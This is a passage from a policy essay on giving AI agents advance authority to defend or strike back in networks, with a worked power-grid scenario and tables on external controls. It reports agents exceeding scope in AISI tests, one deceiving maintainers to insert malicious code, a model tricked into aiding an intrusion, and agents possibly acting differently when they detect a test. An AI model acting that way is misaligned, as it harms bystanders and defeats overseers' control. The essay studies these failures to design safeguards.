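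The decision therefore commits the parties to a process and does not restrict any weapon. A navy may leave its Phalanx guns on automatic as before, subject to the general law of war and its own national rules, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Congress may tighten the American rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. At that stage the provision was only a committee text.

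Even a binding instrument might leave out much of what pre-delegation involves. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so it doesn't cover nuclear command, and a program that disables a foreign server may not count as a weapon. Erskine and Miller also argue that diplomats discussing international regulation have concentrated on how a machine selects targets during a war and have paid far less attention to whether it may start one.

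## Can the same limits govern AI systems that defend or strike back?

A government can give an AI agent an order with the same six limits as the ship captain's, but it can enforce some of them differently. The limits work on the captain only if he understands and obeys them. An agent acts through software, so engineers can use other software to block some of its actions. If the network has no route to a foreign server, the agent cannot attack that server, even if it misreads the situation.

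Only some limits can be enforced by software separate from the AI agent, because that software has to be simple enough to trust. It can check an address, a time of day or a count, but it cannot determine whether an attack is under way, who is responsible or how much force would be proportionate, so those judgements stay with the agent or a person.

### What engineers can enforce from outside

| Limit | What a control outside the model can enforce | What rests on judgement |
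|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Keys that stay locked until separate sensors send an agreed signal | Whether the signal means an attack |
| Attribution | Almost nothing | Who is responsible, and whether they meant it |
| Timing | Keys that expire at a set hour | Whether the attack is over |
| Target | Which addresses the agent can reach | What the machine at that address does, and for whom |
| Means | Which systems accept the agent's commands, and how many an hour | How much is proportionate |
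| Reporting or recall | A log the agent cannot edit, and a person who can revoke its keys | What to bring to that person's attention |

The outside controls are strongest on timing. Eisenhower's generals lost their authority when they could reach the president again, but they had to notice this and admit it. A key that expires at six o'clock doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. However, it expires at six even if the attack is still going on, and it restrains an agent only if the agent has no other key. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face had collected some of the company's credentials.)

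Limiting an AI agent's tools restrains it less reliably than withholding missiles restrains a ship, because an agent that writes programs may be able to make a tool that nobody gave it. Restricting which machines accept its commands is safer than restricting which programs it starts with.

Officials could identify attackers in advance by listing hostile machines, but they would then be making the judgement themselves, perhaps months too early. Controls enforced from outside an agent suit interception much better than counterstrikes. Engineers can restrict an agent that blocks traffic to one network, a few permissions and a deadline. An agent that strikes back needs a route out of the network, and once it has one, a bystander's safety depends largely on whether the agent has correctly identified the attacker.

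### Officer, automatic system and agent

| | Officer | Automatic system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case nobody foresaw | Can hold fire or ask | Applies its rule anyway | Can adapt, perhaps in a way nobody intended |
| Fear and tiredness | Affect him | Do not affect it | Do not affect it, but a hard task or a deadline can change what it does |
| Deception | An enemy can lie to him | An enemy can imitate the trigger | An enemy can do both |
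| Testing beforehand | A few exercises | Thorough, for faults that somebody has thought of | Thousands of runs, though it may act differently if it detects a test |
| A mistake | May be his alone | Recurs wherever the same rule is in use | Can recur in every copy of the model |

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop presumably picture someone like Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 doubted a warning of a five-missile attack. A system with fixed rules would have doubted the warning only if somebody had written a rule for that case. An AI agent might notice by itself that the attack was oddly small, but whoever delegated the decision to it could not count on that.

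An AI agent that can weigh arguments can also be persuaded by false ones. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, describes a case that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group had used the company's model to do most of the work in an intrusion against about thirty organisations, after convincing the model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. A defending agent would be especially vulnerable to this deception, because the false story would match its assigned task.

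### A bounded order for a power grid

Suppose an electricity company has an AI agent defend its computer network at night, under this hypothetical order:

> If the control centre's sensors and a substation's sensors both report commands that no operator sent, you may act without asking. You may block incoming traffic, suspend user accounts and disconnect office computers, up to twenty in an hour. Do not open or close a circuit breaker, and do not cut the link between the control centre and any substation. Do not enter any machine the company does not own, and do not start or instruct another agent. Your keys work for four hours, and any of three duty engineers can renew or revoke them. Report each action as you take it. If you are unsure whether this order allows an action, do not take it, and call an engineer.

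The company can enforce most of these limits from outside the agent. A separate program compares the two sensors, issues the keys, counts the disconnections and keeps the log. A firewall keeps the agent from reaching other people's machines, and the circuit breakers do not accept the agent's commands. Only the instruction about what to do when unsure depends entirely on the agent. The ban on instructing other agents is meant to prevent a repeat of Admiral Felt's sub-delegation, which gave authority to officers Washington had not chosen.

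These controls also limit the damage if an intruder takes over the agent. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers that need separate safeguards, but the twenty-computer limit restricts both.

Now suppose somebody breaks in.

- **02:10:** The control centre's sensors report a command that no operator sent. The substations report nothing, so the keys stay locked and the agent can only alert an engineer.
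- **02:14:** A substation also reports a strange command, and the keys unlock until 06:14. The agent suspends the contractor's account that sent the commands. It does not need to know who is using the account.
- **02:50:** The intruder has spread through the office computers, and the agent has disconnected twenty of them. The counter refuses the next one. An engineer checks and finds that this computer runs the phone line on which the public reports fallen cables, so she leaves it connected and watches it.
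- **03:20:** The intruder reaches the server that carries commands to the substations. The agent could stop him by disconnecting the server, but the order forbids it.

The order gives the engineer no further guidance. If she leaves the server connected, the intruder may be able to black out a city. If she disconnects it, the control centre can no longer operate the substations, and she has to send crews to run them by hand. The better choice depends on the weather, the hospitals' generators and what the intruder wants, so any rule the company wrote in advance would have been a guess. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The company can do that at 03:20 only if it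 has already prepared.

The agent may also have traced the intruder to a server abroad. Disabling that server might end the attack, but it would mean breaking into a stranger's machine, possibly another victim's. The company has no authority to do that, so it cannot authorize the agent to do it. The company can give the server's address to the government.

If the intruder has also cut the engineers' phones, nobody can renew the keys at 06:14. Eisenhower's Instructions gave commanders more authority when they lost contact, whereas this order leaves the agent with less. That is safer, but it gives the intruder a reason to cut the phones. The company can reduce the harm by leaving existing blocks in place when the keys expire, even though the agent can take no new steps.

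### Do agents stay inside the scope they are given?

At 03:20 the agent has a task it cannot finish by permitted means. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break the rules.

AISI reached this view after an incident of its own, which it disclosed in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent acted against people or organisations outside the exercise.

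| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring and stopped every run within an hour.

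Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them.

It is debatable whether these agents disobeyed an order. According to OpenAI, they were told which networks they could attack and that several other systems were off limits, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" with the filters off and no limits on the network. He has a point about the set-up, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to finish the task as intended. They did not reliably use common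 sense to fill the gaps in their orders, as a sensible officer would.

AISI then ran simulations in which no agent could reach a real target, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in the September results, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. A written target list in an advance order would look much like these revised instructions, which Astra did not always follow.

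Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which is encouraging, but an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The power company's instruction to call an engineer could fail in the same way if an answering machine picked up. Approval should therefore take the form of a key that only an engineer can issue, so that the agent doesn't have to interpret a reply.

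AISI names one main weakness in these results: the model may have acted differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

By contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be right because the tests used different tasks. OpenAI measured a broad range of ordinary work, while AISI drew on earlier incidents and gave the model a summary of failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. A model could behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck. AISI's test is more relevant here because an order to defend or retaliate applies when things have already gone wrong.

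OpenAI also suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes the suspension to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the risk seriously enough to delay a product, but it does not show whether the new model exceeded its limits, or how often.

### Could an agent break its own locks?

Limits imposed from outside an AI system work only if the system can't get through them. In December 2026 AISI published a test of two models on a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models built or repaired their own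 tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), so a list of permitted programs would not have restrained them much.

The test conditions made it easier for the models to break in. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to respond. The models had also been told to break in. An agent told to stay inside its limits might never try, and in the July incident none of AISI's agents tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated them from its other systems.

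A defending agent already operates inside the network and holds some of its keys, so the program that issues and revokes those keys should run on equipment the agent cannot reach.

Human mistakes alone undermined several of the year's limits. In the December test, a badly configured router let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems because another company's test environment was still connected to the internet. A limit may be more dangerous when engineers wrongly believe they have enforced it than when they know they haven't, because nobody is watching for the agent to cross it.

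### Controls on the agent

Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the model to decide whether the agent may act, preferably one anchored in hardware that the agent does not control. It should evaluate whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to serious damage. The power company's counter is a crude version of this. Disconnecting one office computer does little harm, but once the counter reaches twenty, a person must check what the agent is about to cut off.

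A counter cannot detect subtler combinations. A checker that could would need judgement. If its designers used a second AI model for this, an intruder could try to deceive that model too. Oktenli raises this objection against safeguards inside the model, but it also applies to his own checker once the checker has to interpret what the agent is doing.

Oktenli also wants the system to pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. This is a good rule for a drone about to strike near civilian infrastructure. For retaliation after a decapitation strike, it would defeat the purpose of pre-delegation, which is to act when no authorisation can arrive. The September results are a good reason for a government to apply the rule to every counterstrike anyway, and so not pre-delegate any to machines. In defence, doing nothing can be more harmful than acting, so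 Oktenli would let a system act alone when the stakes are low and it can reverse what it does.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that soldiers act as a check because they can question or refuse an order. If machines that always obey replace them, one hacker, one disloyal commander or one faulty system at the top could turn most of a country's forces against the country. He recommends three kinds of safeguard that nuclear states already use in nuclear command.

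*Integrity of command* means that forces act only on genuine orders, which they can verify cryptographically. This rule would have stopped Astra from treating an automated reply as approval. It offers less protection with an advance order, which can be genuine even though its conditions have not been met.

*Containment* limits how much of the force any one part of the system can reach. It also has to cover groups of agents, because fifty agents that may each disconnect twenty computers an hour can together disconnect a thousand. In AISI's July runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task. Containment also means avoiding a weakness that every unit shares, which is difficult if they all run copies of one model.

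*Soundness of command* checks the person at the top by requiring a second person to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects leaders to resist this because it limits them, while the other safeguards protect their control. American practice supports him. The United States has had locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, but a president can still order their use alone.

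Requiring a second signature on an advance order would add little burden, because the order's author has weeks to get one. Clark Clifford's 1968 review of the Johnson-era plan shows how much a second reader can find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct similar reviews that take AI into account.

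### Controls on the people who approve

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide whenever an autonomous system is about to use lethal force, though commanders could waive this minimum if they notified Congress. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

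Part of that evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver can learn a lot by looking at the road, but somebody deciding whether to fire at a radar contact may need information that is not on the screen. The group also argues that manual and automatic control hardly differ when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which weakens its case for a five-second rule. The proposal's main value is that officials would have to justify removing the human rather than keeping one. It could affect an artillery battery that fires automatically at the source of a shell, but not a Phalanx gun, which is exempt as a time-critical defence, or the grid agent, which does not use lethal force.

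More time does not help much if the person cannot check the machine. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended with 0.94 confidence. His legal adviser gets thirty of those seconds, and neither has a published procedure for what to ask. The best of the questions the article suggests is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The Patriot crew lacked such independent evidence when it shot down the Tornado.

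In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) examine systems that only advise. Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning expect faster detection to give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to spend that time checking whether the system was right, since even a very accurate one could produce a rare false alarm. Checking would take longer if nobody could see why the system raised the alarm. They add that lawyers have hardly explored what follows if a state sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack.

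Commanders can also impose time pressure that the situation does not require. Amoroso and colleagues cite a press investigation in which one unnamed source described spending about twenty seconds on each person in Gaza whom Lavender, an Israeli military system, had marked as a target. The Israeli military has called the figures baseless and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts.

Proposed safeguards include screens designed to slow people down at critical decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism about the system's advice. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends much the same and adds standards for military purchases. These measures would help most when a commander has created the time pressure, because he can also remove it. They would help much less during a missile attack, when a crew trained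 to doubt every alarm may be too slow to stop a real missile.

### Would a machine keep to its orders better than a frightened officer?

The best argument for delegating to machines is that people break limits under pressure. The crew of the *Vincennes* misreported an airliner that their computers had recorded correctly, and an Iranian operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner without approval in 2020. A launcher that stayed locked until an approval code arrived would have prevented the 2020 shootdown, but it would also have left the Iranian crew defenceless if the aircraft had been a missile.

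That argument is sound for expiry times and lists of addresses if a correctly configured control outside the agent enforces them. But the strictness then comes from that control, and governments can put locks on officers' weapons too. They can usually restrict an agent more completely, because everything it does passes through a computer, whereas an officer can telephone someone or persuade a colleague to help.

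The case is much weaker if the limit is only written in the agent's instructions. Astra sometimes went beyond a list of permitted systems even when it was not under attack. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline, though the scenarios also differed in other ways. The pressure of a task can change what an agent does even if the agent feels no fear. None of these tests gave human officers the same orders, so they cannot show whether people would have done better.

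Agents do have one advantage over officers. A government can test an agent on the same order thousands of times before relying on it, far more often than any general has rehearsed his instructions. It could run the grid agent through the 03:20 crisis in every kind of weather and rewrite the order each time the agent cut the wrong link. The results would still be uncertain, because the agent might recognise the simulation and behave differently.
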